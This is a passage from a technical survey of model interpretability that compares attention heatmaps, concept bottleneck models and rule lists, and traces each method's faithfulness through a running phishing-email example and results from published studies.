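| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights beat equal weights and the simple network's own weights on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anemia, to its majority of positive cases and a few predictive words that any well-performing model has to attend to. The adversarial weights for anemia also stayed closer to the original weights.

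This test measures how useful the weights are to a second, simple network, not whether the first network relied on the shaded words. A recurrent model might give "waste" a large weight, which would help the simple network find the word, but base its own decision on evidence that the encoder has spread over the whole review. The weights also came from a model that had read the full text, so they could pass on some context that the simple network was not supposed to have.

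Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test produced the adversarial model and fixed the flaw they had criticized. They trained a complete model, including the component that computes attention, to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights differ as much as possible from the original's. One setting controlled the balance between these two goals. Because a single model had to work for every text, the training could not adjust the attention weights for each text separately.

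Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that predicted about as well as the originals but used different attention weights. For diabetes, one matched the original's F1 score of 0.775 with an average divergence between the weights of 0.409, but raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. For full film reviews, another reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 compared with the original's 0.902. For the short sentences, the weights could change almost without limit with hardly any loss in score. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had suggested.

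Jain and Wallace's correlations still hold, as does their broader warning that a recurrent model's prediction often does not depend on its particular attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that replacing the attention weights of a trained model is poor evidence for that warning, that attention matters more on some datasets than on others, and that trained weights tend to be higher on words relevant to the task. They also confirmed that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, and wrote that this should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They accepted that heatmaps might still be plausible explanations, though neither paper had tested this with people.

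### Intervention tests in 2026

Attention weights explain predictions in some models but not in others, so researchers who want to show an attention heatmap have to test their own model. Some now do this by removing the inputs the model attends to. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) present a network that forecasts measurements, such as a patient's next lab result, and uses attention to weigh the most recent values of other variables. For each prediction, they erased the three variables with the highest weights, rescaled the rest, and compared the result with erasing the bottom three. On a set of hospital records with 37 variables, erasing the top three increased the mean squared error by 0.0417, while erasing the bottom three changed it by about 0.00001.

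Joshi and Hauskrecht take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The network's design makes that believable, because it processes each variable separately before the attention step, much like the models without an encoder that did well in Serrano and Smith's tests. But the comparison is easy to pass. A variable with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to a weighted average, so erasing the three variables with the lowest weights could hardly have had much effect. Serrano and Smith's models also usually passed when the comparison was with a random state and failed when it was with a ranking by gradient, which Joshi and Hauskrecht do not report trying.

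In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) found that attention was a poor explanation of the predictions of a model for recognizing pain in sheep. They wanted to explain the model's scores in the terms of a clinical scale. For each eye, ear or nose in a photograph, the model distributed attention over four short descriptions, such as "ears rotated backward". Removing a description changed the logit by only about 0.0001, even though the attention maps looked sensible and a learned gate that controls how much the descriptions contribute stayed open. The description with the most attention matched the predicted level of pain in 32.6% of the regions.

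The attention step mixed the descriptions into the model's internal vectors, but the photograph's own features also reached the classifier by a direct path, so the classifier could predict the level of pain without the descriptions. A farmer who saw "ears rotated backward" highlighted would have learned almost nothing about why the model reported pain, even if the sheep's ears were rotated backward.

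In a third case, the same attention mechanism passed on one kind of input and failed on another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studies a fake-voice detector that has to recognize both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real speaker. A large pretrained network processes the audio in layers, and six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements attend to thirteen of those layers. The resulting six-by-thirteen map of attention weights appears to show which layer each group draws on.

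Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and recorded how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (rank correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only thirteen layers. The positive result also rests on a small sample and a single trained model.

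A further test suggests why the two cases differ. Won removed the whole branch that contains the hand-designed measurements and the attention step. The error rate for replayed recordings rose from 2.00% to 2.76%, so the branch helped the detector. For synthetic speech, the error rate fell from 2.19% to 1.52%. The pretrained network already captures the evidence of synthesis, which reaches the classifier by a second path, as the photograph's features do in the sheep model. Replaying a recording leaves traces of the loudspeaker, microphone and room, which the pretrained network has learned to ignore but the hand-designed measurements capture.

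Despite this, the map was stable. When Won recomputed it on 200 random resamples of the test recordings, the average correlation between versions was 0.99, and the most attended cell was the same every time. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, so the map will be stable if they are consistent. But the map does not show how the classifier uses the attended information afterwards, which determines how much that information matters. Suppose a phishing classifier relies almost entirely on the sender's address, which it receives separately, but also has an attention step that reliably picks out deadlines. The map will shade "today" in email after email, even though deleting the deadline will hardly ever change the label.

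Whether attention passes these tests therefore seems to depend on two conditions. First, the classifier must need the output of the attention step, which it did not in the sheep, synthetic speech or news tasks. Second, each position must mainly contain information about the input it is labelled with, which is often not the case after a recurrent encoder. Developers can easily check whether the classifier needs attention by removing the attention branch, as Won did, or by training a version with equal weights.

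Studies of language models that generate text give further reason for caution about treating attention as an explanation. Dangal and Shakya found that extra attention to prepositions and punctuation did not reliably improve predictions. They also tested how well models retrieve a fact from earlier in a text. Each test text contained four invented facts, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. In OPT, average attention to a token 80 places back is about 82% lower than to one five places back. Yet OPT succeeded in 84% of trials when the fact was 80 tokens away and in 36% when it was 10 away. OPT can therefore retrieve facts well at a distance where its average attention is low. This doesn't prove that distance helps, because the facts were also further apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

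Interventions can put a model in a state it has never been in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions that the model's training has prepared it for. Training does not prepare a model for Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights, so this definition puts Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection in a more general form. It does not prepare an ordinary network for zeroed weights either, although rescaling the remaining weights helps. A large effect after an erasure might thus be partly a reaction to unfamiliar input. A tiny effect, as in the sheep model, is harder to dismiss in this way, although the remaining descriptions could still have made up for the missing one.

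### Agreement with human highlights

Another common test compares the heatmap with words that people have marked as reasons for the label. This measures plausibility, is easy to score, and appeals to anyone who wants a model to reason as people do. But the people who mark the words see only the text, so their marks cannot contain information about what the model used. The two phishing classifiers with identical heatmaps and opposite labels would get the same agreement score.

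In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the attention of hate speech detectors separately for faithfulness and for overlap with the words that annotators marked. Some of the detectors had been trained to attend to those words. On English posts, an earlier method scored 0.411 for overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, while a variant that trained attention more directly on the marked words scored 0.681. Deleting the attended words should reduce a model's confidence more if its attention is more faithful, but the drop was slightly smaller for the variant, at 0.406 compared with 0.424. Keeping only the attended words preserved the variant's prediction better. The method with the largest drop after deletion, 0.479, had an overlap of 0.504.

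On comments in Portuguese, by contrast, the method with the best overlap also had the largest drop after deletion. So plausibility and measured faithfulness can rise together, but one does not guarantee the other. Muscato and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so the small differences may be due to chance.

There may also be no single set of human highlights to match. Three annotators marked each English post, and their agreement on which words to mark was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts who marked the Portuguese comments reached 0.62. A majority vote hides this disagreement, and a heatmap that differs from the majority may still match one of the annotators.

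In some applications, attention agrees poorly with human annotations. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examined three networks that assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, and compared the words that received the most attention with phrases that people had marked. Hardly any whole phrases matched, however many words the comparison included, and the paper concludes that the networks' highlights do not align with human explanations. The highlights are therefore implausible, but they could still be faithful, since a network may rely on words that no medical coder would mark.

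Training on human marks can improve both a map's overlap with those marks and its faithfulness if the map depends more closely than attention weights do on what affects the output. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers to concentrate on the regions inside outlines of the relevant object. The overlap between the model's map and the outlines was between 34% and 81%, compared with at most 13% for a rival method that used automatically estimated regions. Faithfulness, which they define as how much the attended regions influence the decision, improved by more than 35% over recent work. However, their "attention" map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of the label's score. Training such a map directly constrains how the output responds to each region, whereas training attention weights does not constrain the rest of the network in this way.

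A close match with human highlights can conceal a fault. Suppose most of the fraudulent emails in the training data came from one source and ended with the same legal notice, and the classifier learned to rely on that notice. A faithful heatmap would shade the notice, which would make it a poor match with human highlights but would alert the reader to the problem. If developers then trained the attention weights to match the highlights, the heatmap would shade the deadline instead, and the reader would have no reason to look at the notice, even though it could still decide the label through the other hidden states. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that attention maps can mislead people about which features a model relies on.

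## How a concept bottleneck predicts a label

An attention heatmap doesn't show which label a word counted toward, and the network may reach the label by another path. A concept bottleneck model avoids both problems by computing the label from a list of named scores and nothing else. Its concept encoder g turns the input x into one score per concept, and its label predictor f turns those scores into the predicted label ŷ:

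ŷ = f(g(x))

For the phishing email, g is a neural network that takes the text as input and outputs three scores between 0 and 1, for time pressure (T), a request to open an attachment (A) and a routine operational tone (O). The label predictor receives only these scores, so two emails with the same scores always get the same label.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and traced the idea to two 2009 systems, one for recognizing faces and the other for identifying animals. Both systems predicted visual attributes first, then used them to make the identification. Neural networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon overtook them, which left the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy.

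### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example needs the correct concept values c and the correct label y. The loss L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the correct one, and L_C does the same for the concepts, summed over all of them. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, which sum these losses over the training examples.

| Scheme | What training minimizes for g | What training minimizes for f |
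|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | The same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the label predictor f is trained only on the true concept values, so it learns nothing about the errors of the encoder g. If g often misclassifies forged notices as routine office prose, f will still rely on the concept score O as if it were always correct.

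Sequential training lets f learn how reliable each score is, so f will probably give O a smaller weight if g detects O badly. The weight then depends on both how strongly a routine tone indicates a legitimate email and how well g detects that tone, and a person who finds the weight too small can't tell which is the cause.

Joint training also changes g to make the label more accurate. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to label accuracy. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Because errors in predicting the label can change the scores, a score may come to contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage.

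### The email, term by term

Suppose that f is linear and that training has produced this formula:

logit = 2T + 1.5A − 2.5O − 1

The encoder gives the email scores of 0.9 for T, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for O. The logit is then 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.25 − 1 = 1.75, which corresponds to a fraud probability of about 0.85.

Each concept's term shows how far it moved the total toward or away from fraud. The deadline added 1.8, the attachment request added 1.2, and the slight office style of the writing subtracted 0.25. The constant −1 is the total for an email with none of the three concepts. A person can dispute a concept's score, for example by objecting that the email mentions a file without asking anyone to open it. They can also dispute a weight, which the model applies to every email.

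To check the weights, the person can work out the result for every combination of present and absent concepts.

| T | A | O | Logit | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −1 | 0.27 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 0.73 |
| no | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| no | no | yes | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| yes | yes | no | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| yes | no | yes | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| no | yes | yes | −2 | 0.12 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0.50 |

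Someone whose colleagues write "need this by noon" every day might object to a deadline alone being enough for the label "fraudulent". A security officer might object to the row with only an attachment request and a routine tone, since a forged invoice looks like that. Neither needs to know anything about neural networks to make these objections.

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one and recomputes the label. Suppose the reader recognizes the notice as their bank's standard wording and sets O to 1. The logit falls to 1.8 + 1.2 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the fraud probability to about 0.38, so the label changes to "legitimate". With the other scores unchanged, any value of O above 0.8 gives this label. The reader now knows that the decision depends on a judgement about tone, which is the judgement people are most likely to disagree about.

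The intervention changes a number inside the model, not the email. It doesn't show what the classifier would do if the sender rewrote the message in a routine office tone, because rewriting might also soften the deadline and lower T. It also doesn't show that a routine tone makes an email legitimate. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis and changing the patient's swelling wouldn't affect the disease.

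Interventions work because the model computes the label from the concept scores. Some other networks predict both the concepts and the label directly from the same internal vector. Their displayed outputs can look identical to a concept bottleneck's, but editing a concept score has no effect on the label.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on two tasks. In the first, the model had to predict the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, are features that radiologists use to assign the grade, so the list was close to complete by definition. The second task used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color as concepts. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same attribute values, whatever the photograph showed.

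The table compares the bottlenecks with a standard network trained only on labels. The knee results are root mean square errors, and the bird results are percentages of wrong answers. The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover the concepts from its internal vectors.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
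| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee task, the bottlenecks did as well as the standard network or slightly better, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird task, the bottlenecks were between 2 and 7 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. A concept error rate of 3.4% on the bird task means that almost four of the 112 attributes are wrong per photograph on average.

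To measure how much interventions help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset, which stood in for an expert's corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label predictor was trained on true values. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, partly because they corrected the groups in random order. They call the bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species always share the same attributes.

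Accurate scores did not guarantee that corrections would help. In one joint model for the knees, λ was so low that correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Replacing the small neural network that predicted the knee label with a linear formula made corrections less effective, although accuracy before the corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, which is a drawback for anyone who wants both a readable formula and a model that responds well to corrections.

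For the birds, the sequential and joint label predictors received unbounded numbers instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious value for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each number in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

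In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues don't expect this advantage for every set of concepts.

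### Accuracy in 2026

The accuracy gap is now very small in some settings and still large in others. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares bottlenecks with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on the vectors that a large image network produces. With a recent image network, the bottleneck classified 100 kinds of object with 96.1% accuracy, against 96.6% for the probe. With an older network and a different model for scoring the concepts, the figures were 85.5% and 91.3%. For recognizing 365 kinds of place, they were 35.4% and 47.3%. On CUB, the paper's bottleneck reached 86.7%, against 82.5% for Koh and colleagues' standard network, but it started from a network that had already learned to tell the species apart.

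The model's accuracy depends heavily on whether its concepts contain enough information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list, and argues that concept lists are normally incomplete. In experiments on CUB with fewer concepts, independently trained models lost the most accuracy. The email model has the same problem because none of its three concepts covers the sender's address. Two emails with identical concept scores get the same label even if one comes from the bank's own domain and the other from a misspelled imitation.

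Developers can respond by finding more concepts or by giving the label predictor more information than the displayed scores. With the second option, a person can no longer check everything the predictor uses by reading those scores.

### Vectors behind the scores

Espinosa Zarlenga describes concept models in a general form, in which the encoder produces a vector of m numbers for each concept. The label predictor receives these vectors, and a scoring function turns them into the scores that people see. In the plain bottleneck, m is 1 and the scoring function leaves the number unchanged, so people see exactly what the label predictor uses. When m is larger, each score only summarizes the vector that the label predictor uses.

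The best-known model with longer vectors is the concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, v⁺ for the case that the concept is present and v⁻ for the case that it is absent. A scoring function estimates from both the probability p that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

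v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

A person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values so the label predictor would learn to respond to corrections.

The displayed scores do not determine the label in this model, because v⁺ and v⁻ depend on the input. Suppose each vector has two entries and the label predictor adds both of them to the logit. For one email, the vectors for T are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A score of 0.9 gives the mixture (1.3, 0.5), which contributes 1.8 toward fraud, as in the linear formula. For another email, the vectors are (1.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, −2.5). If the scoring function uses only the first entries, T is again 0.9, but the mixture is (1.3, −2.5) and contributes −1.2. A person sees the same high score for time pressure in both emails and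 can't tell that T counts against fraud in the second. Setting T to 1 in the second email only raises its contribution to −1.

Concept embeddings work well with incomplete lists of concepts. When sorting photographs of celebrities into 256 classes with only six concepts, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a similar network without concepts. Correct interventions improved it a great deal, and a few wrong ones did little damage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. If so, this information helps the model tolerate mistaken corrections, but it also means that the concept scores don't fully explain the model's predictions.

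A simpler way to handle an incomplete concept list is to add a bypass, which lets the label depend on something other than the displayed scores. Hybrid bottlenecks do this by placing unnamed numbers next to the concept scores. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests, these models were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect, presumably because the unnamed numbers still contained the information behind the original prediction.

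Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make the unnamed variables respond to corrections. Their model learns a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts and the unnamed variables. When someone corrects a concept, the model moves the related unnamed variables to the values expected given the correction. If an unnamed variable tends to be high when O is high, setting O to 1 raises it too. The model predicted better than its competitors on several tasks with incomplete concepts, and corrections remained effective. The label still depends on the unnamed variables as well as the concept scores.

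### Concepts that other models propose and label

Labeling concepts takes a lot of work, since somebody has to judge every concept in every training example. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate descriptive phrases and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to align the phrases with the images. Across 11 datasets, their bottlenecks were 11.7% more accurate than linear probes when each class had one training example, and about as accurate when each class had more.

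In many concept bottleneck models, the concept scores determine the label, and people can read the formula that connects them. But a score may not measure the concept it is named after. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law. Bottlenecks of a common design still recognized 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy.

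The reason is a matter of algebra. These models multiply the image vector z by one matrix to get the concept scores, and multiply the scores by another to get the label:

logits = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z

The product of W_f and W_c is a single matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the image vector. With enough concepts, training can find a W_f that makes this classifier accurate for almost any W_c, including one derived from gibberish. Tapli and colleagues say that such models bypass the concepts. The label still comes from the displayed scores, but the names attached to those scores make no difference.

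Adding a nonlinear step to the encoder made the choice of concepts matter, and accuracy with random words fell by roughly 25 percentage points. This is evidence that the set of concepts as a whole has some influence, but it doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after. Tapli and colleagues want further tests for hidden information.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained the usual label predictor on concept scores for synthetic images of objects with a known shape, color and texture. Then they replaced it with a fixed predictor that applies the correct rule, for example that a red, striped square belongs to the class of red, striped squares. The fixed predictor works out the label from the scores as a person reading them would.

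| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with the trained label predictor | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use labels from pretrained vision models. In each case, the trained label predictor learned to get the right answer from scores that would mislead a person. With Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, someone applying the correct rule would do barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. Random labeling errors did little harm because they cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors do not, such as when a labeling model reports a boat wherever it detects water. The test is difficult for the vision models because they learned from natural photographs, not geometric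 shapes on a white background. Still, accuracy on the final task did not reveal the problem.

Another approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal vector as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection. It then repeatedly adds the pattern that best explains the remaining difference between the bottleneck and a black-box "teacher". Across six image datasets, the bottleneck needed 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. It can also stop early on easy inputs. It recognized one gorilla with 90% confidence using two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a photograph of a polar bear.

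The label depends only on the scores of the selected patterns. But an automatic procedure names these patterns, and Stammer and colleagues say that people should still check the names. This is feasible because there are about a hundred of them. Stammer and colleagues also warn that if a teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the resulting bottleneck will too.

### Bottlenecks for text

In text classification, a language model can act as the concept encoder. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which GPT-4 scores every concept and a linear formula computes the label from the scores. For the email, this would mean asking GPT-4 whether the text contains time pressure. A reader can inspect the whole formula but not GPT-4's reason for a score. The many queries also limited the system to about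 250 texts per dataset.

Sun and colleagues reduced the resources the approach needs. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each label, and a small text-similarity model scores how well each concept fits each training text. They then train a language model to reproduce these scores, set negative scores to zero, and fit a linear formula that uses few concepts. The scores therefore determine the label, as in the email example.

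Before training, they also set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed that concept for a label other than the text's. The table shows accuracy with and without this correction.

| Dataset | Concepts | Without correction | With correction | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News articles | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
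| Encyclopedia entries | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes almost the whole gap to the black box, but it puts the correct label into the concept scores used in training. Suppose a customer praises a restaurant but adds that it was overpriced. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, so its training score for this positive review is zero. The encoder therefore learns to detect something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". Someone who reads the score as "overpriced" will misunderstand it in mixed reviews, where an explanation would be most useful.

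Crowdworkers saw each concept with the texts that scored highest on it and rated the match 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for a version of the earlier systems that had used only 1,000 labeled texts per dataset. Sun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it measures whether the highest-scoring texts fit the concept's name, so it provides little evidence about the scores for mixed reviews.

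Because the formula is explicit, someone can also remove a concept from all predictions at once. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews in the test set changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price.

### Language models that write text

A model that generates text chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and no list of concepts contains enough information to make that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore add a layer of unnamed numbers beside the concept scores in their generative models. To stop the model from ignoring the concepts, they train a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail.

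The researchers set one concept, such as sports news, to a very high value and checked whether the model wrote text of that kind. It did so in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the extra training. The concepts therefore influence the text but do not fully determine it, because the unnamed layer also contributes to every token.

Steerling-8B, the language model that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents, applies the idea on a larger scale. An automatic pipeline proposed more than 33,000 concepts and labeled the training text with them. Before each prediction, the model splits its internal vector h into three parts:

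h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for many more unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. Training starts with the true values of the named concepts, as in independent training, and gradually replaces them with the model's own predictions. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

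The sum is exact by definition, even if the named concepts have learned nothing, because ε is h minus the other two parts. A person checking the model needs to know how much of a logit comes from the named part. The paper's measure, concept contribution, counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it can be high even when the named part is small. Suppose the logit for "fraudulent" is 5, with 1 from named concepts such as time pressure, 3.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 left over. That person can check and dispute the 1, but can't tell what the other 4 stand for.

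## How explicit rules turn concepts into a decision

A linear label predictor adds up a contribution from each concept. Developers can instead use if-then rules, which assign a label to cases that meet a condition, such as "time pressure and an attachment request". Suppose an email counts as fraudulent if it has time pressure (T) and a request to open an attachment (A) but not a routine operational tone (O). Developers can write this as a rule list, a decision set or a decision tree. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) distinguishes these three forms by how their rules depend on each other.

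| Form | The email rule in this form | How to read it for one email |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | If O, then legitimate; else if T and A, then fraudulent; else legitimate | Go down the list and stop at the first condition that is true |
| Decision set | If T and A and not O, then fraudulent; otherwise legitimate | Check every rule separately, in any order |
| Decision tree | Is O present? If so, legitimate. If not, is T present? If not, legitimate. If so, is A present? If so, fraudulent; if not, legitimate | Start at the first question and follow the answers to a label |

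The rule list, the decision set and the tree assign the same label to any given email, but the reason takes a different form in each. In the rule list, "if T and A, then fraudulent" holds only for emails that the line above did not label, so the full reason for a label from the tenth rule includes the fact that the first nine did not apply. People can read each rule of a decision set on its own, but two rules with different labels may apply to the same email, and the model then needs a way to choose between them. Developers can avoid such conflicts by writing rules for only one label, but then the only reason for the other label is that no rule applied. In a tree, the reason is the path from the first question to the label. Every path starts with the same question, so some paths include unnecessary conditions.

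### Finding the best rule list

Most algorithms for learning lists and trees are greedy. They add whichever condition helps most at each step and don't reconsider it, so nobody knows how far the result is from the best possible one. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. CORELS found the three-rule list for predicting arrest that Rudin offers as an alternative to COMPAS.

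The algorithm looks for the rule list d that minimizes

R(d) = (number of misclassified training examples) / N + λK

where N is the number of training examples, K is the number of rules apart from the final "else", and λ is the penalty per rule. With λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Trying every list is impractical. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 9 billion ways to choose five and put them in order. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and gives each rule the label that most of its training examples have. The first true condition decides the label, so later rules can't correct a mistake that a partial list has already made. This lets CORELS abandon some partial lists. Suppose the best complete list so far has two rules and misclassifies 60 of 1,000 emails, which gives R = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If the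 first two rules of another list already misclassify 70 emails, its R will be at least 0.09 whatever rules follow, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with those two rules.

CORELS also skips rules that apply to too few examples to be worth the penalty. When it has tried the same conditions in several orders, it keeps only the most accurate order, because all of them leave the same examples for later rules to classify. Angelino and colleagues needed this last step to solve most problems of reasonable size. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, they usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The lists predicted new cases about as well as, or better than, two popular greedy tree algorithms.

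Such a proof is useful for Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where a readable model does equally well, because it shows how well the best rule list can fit the data. It covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ, so a tree of the same size or a linear formula might still do better. Angelino and colleagues also point out that their lists don't describe causes or account for some errors being worse than others. A bank would probably rather delay a genuine notice than let a fraudulent one through, but R counts the two mistakes equally.

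### Evaluating the email rule

CORELS needs conditions that are either true or false, but a concept encoder outputs scores. The phishing email scores 0.9 for T, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for O. The simplest solution is to count a concept as present if its score is above 0.5. The email then has T and A but not O, so the rule applies and the label is "fraudulent". If a reader sets O to 1, the rule no longer applies. However, thresholds discard information. An O score of 0.49 has the same effect as 0.1, while 0.51 changes the label.

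Fuzzy logic keeps the scores by letting a statement be partly true, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One version, product logic, defines the operators as follows:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = xy

x or y = x + y − xy

The truth of the email rule is then 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648, and it falls to 0 if O is set to 1. Gödel logic, another version, uses the smallest value for "and", so the same rule has a truth of 0.8. Raising T from 0.9 to 1 then changes nothing, because A is still the smallest value. In product logic every value affects the result, but long rules get lower scores, since ten conditions with a truth of 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35. To work out the result, a reader needs to know which logic the model uses as well as the rule and the scores.

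The result of 0.648 is also not necessarily the probability that the email meets the condition. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that product logic agrees with probability theory only if the conditions are independent. Time pressure and attachment requests often occur together, as in "open the attached form today". Even if the three scores are correct probabilities, the probability of T and A without O could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

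The linear formula from the earlier example, 2T + 1.5A − 2.5O − 1, also labels this email fraudulent, but it defines fraud differently. In a sum, strong evidence of one kind can make up for missing evidence of another, so a deadline alone is enough for a fraud probability of 0.73. The rule requires both the deadline and the attachment request, and a routine tone rules out fraud. The attachment request always adds 1.5 to the linear formula's logit, but its effect on the rule depends on the other scores. With product logic, it adds 0.81 to the rule's truth value at this email's other scores, and nothing if the tone is fully routine.

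The difference matters when a forger imitates routine office prose. When all three concepts are present, the linear formula gives a probability of exactly 0.50, while the rule gives the label "legitimate" with no measure of uncertainty.

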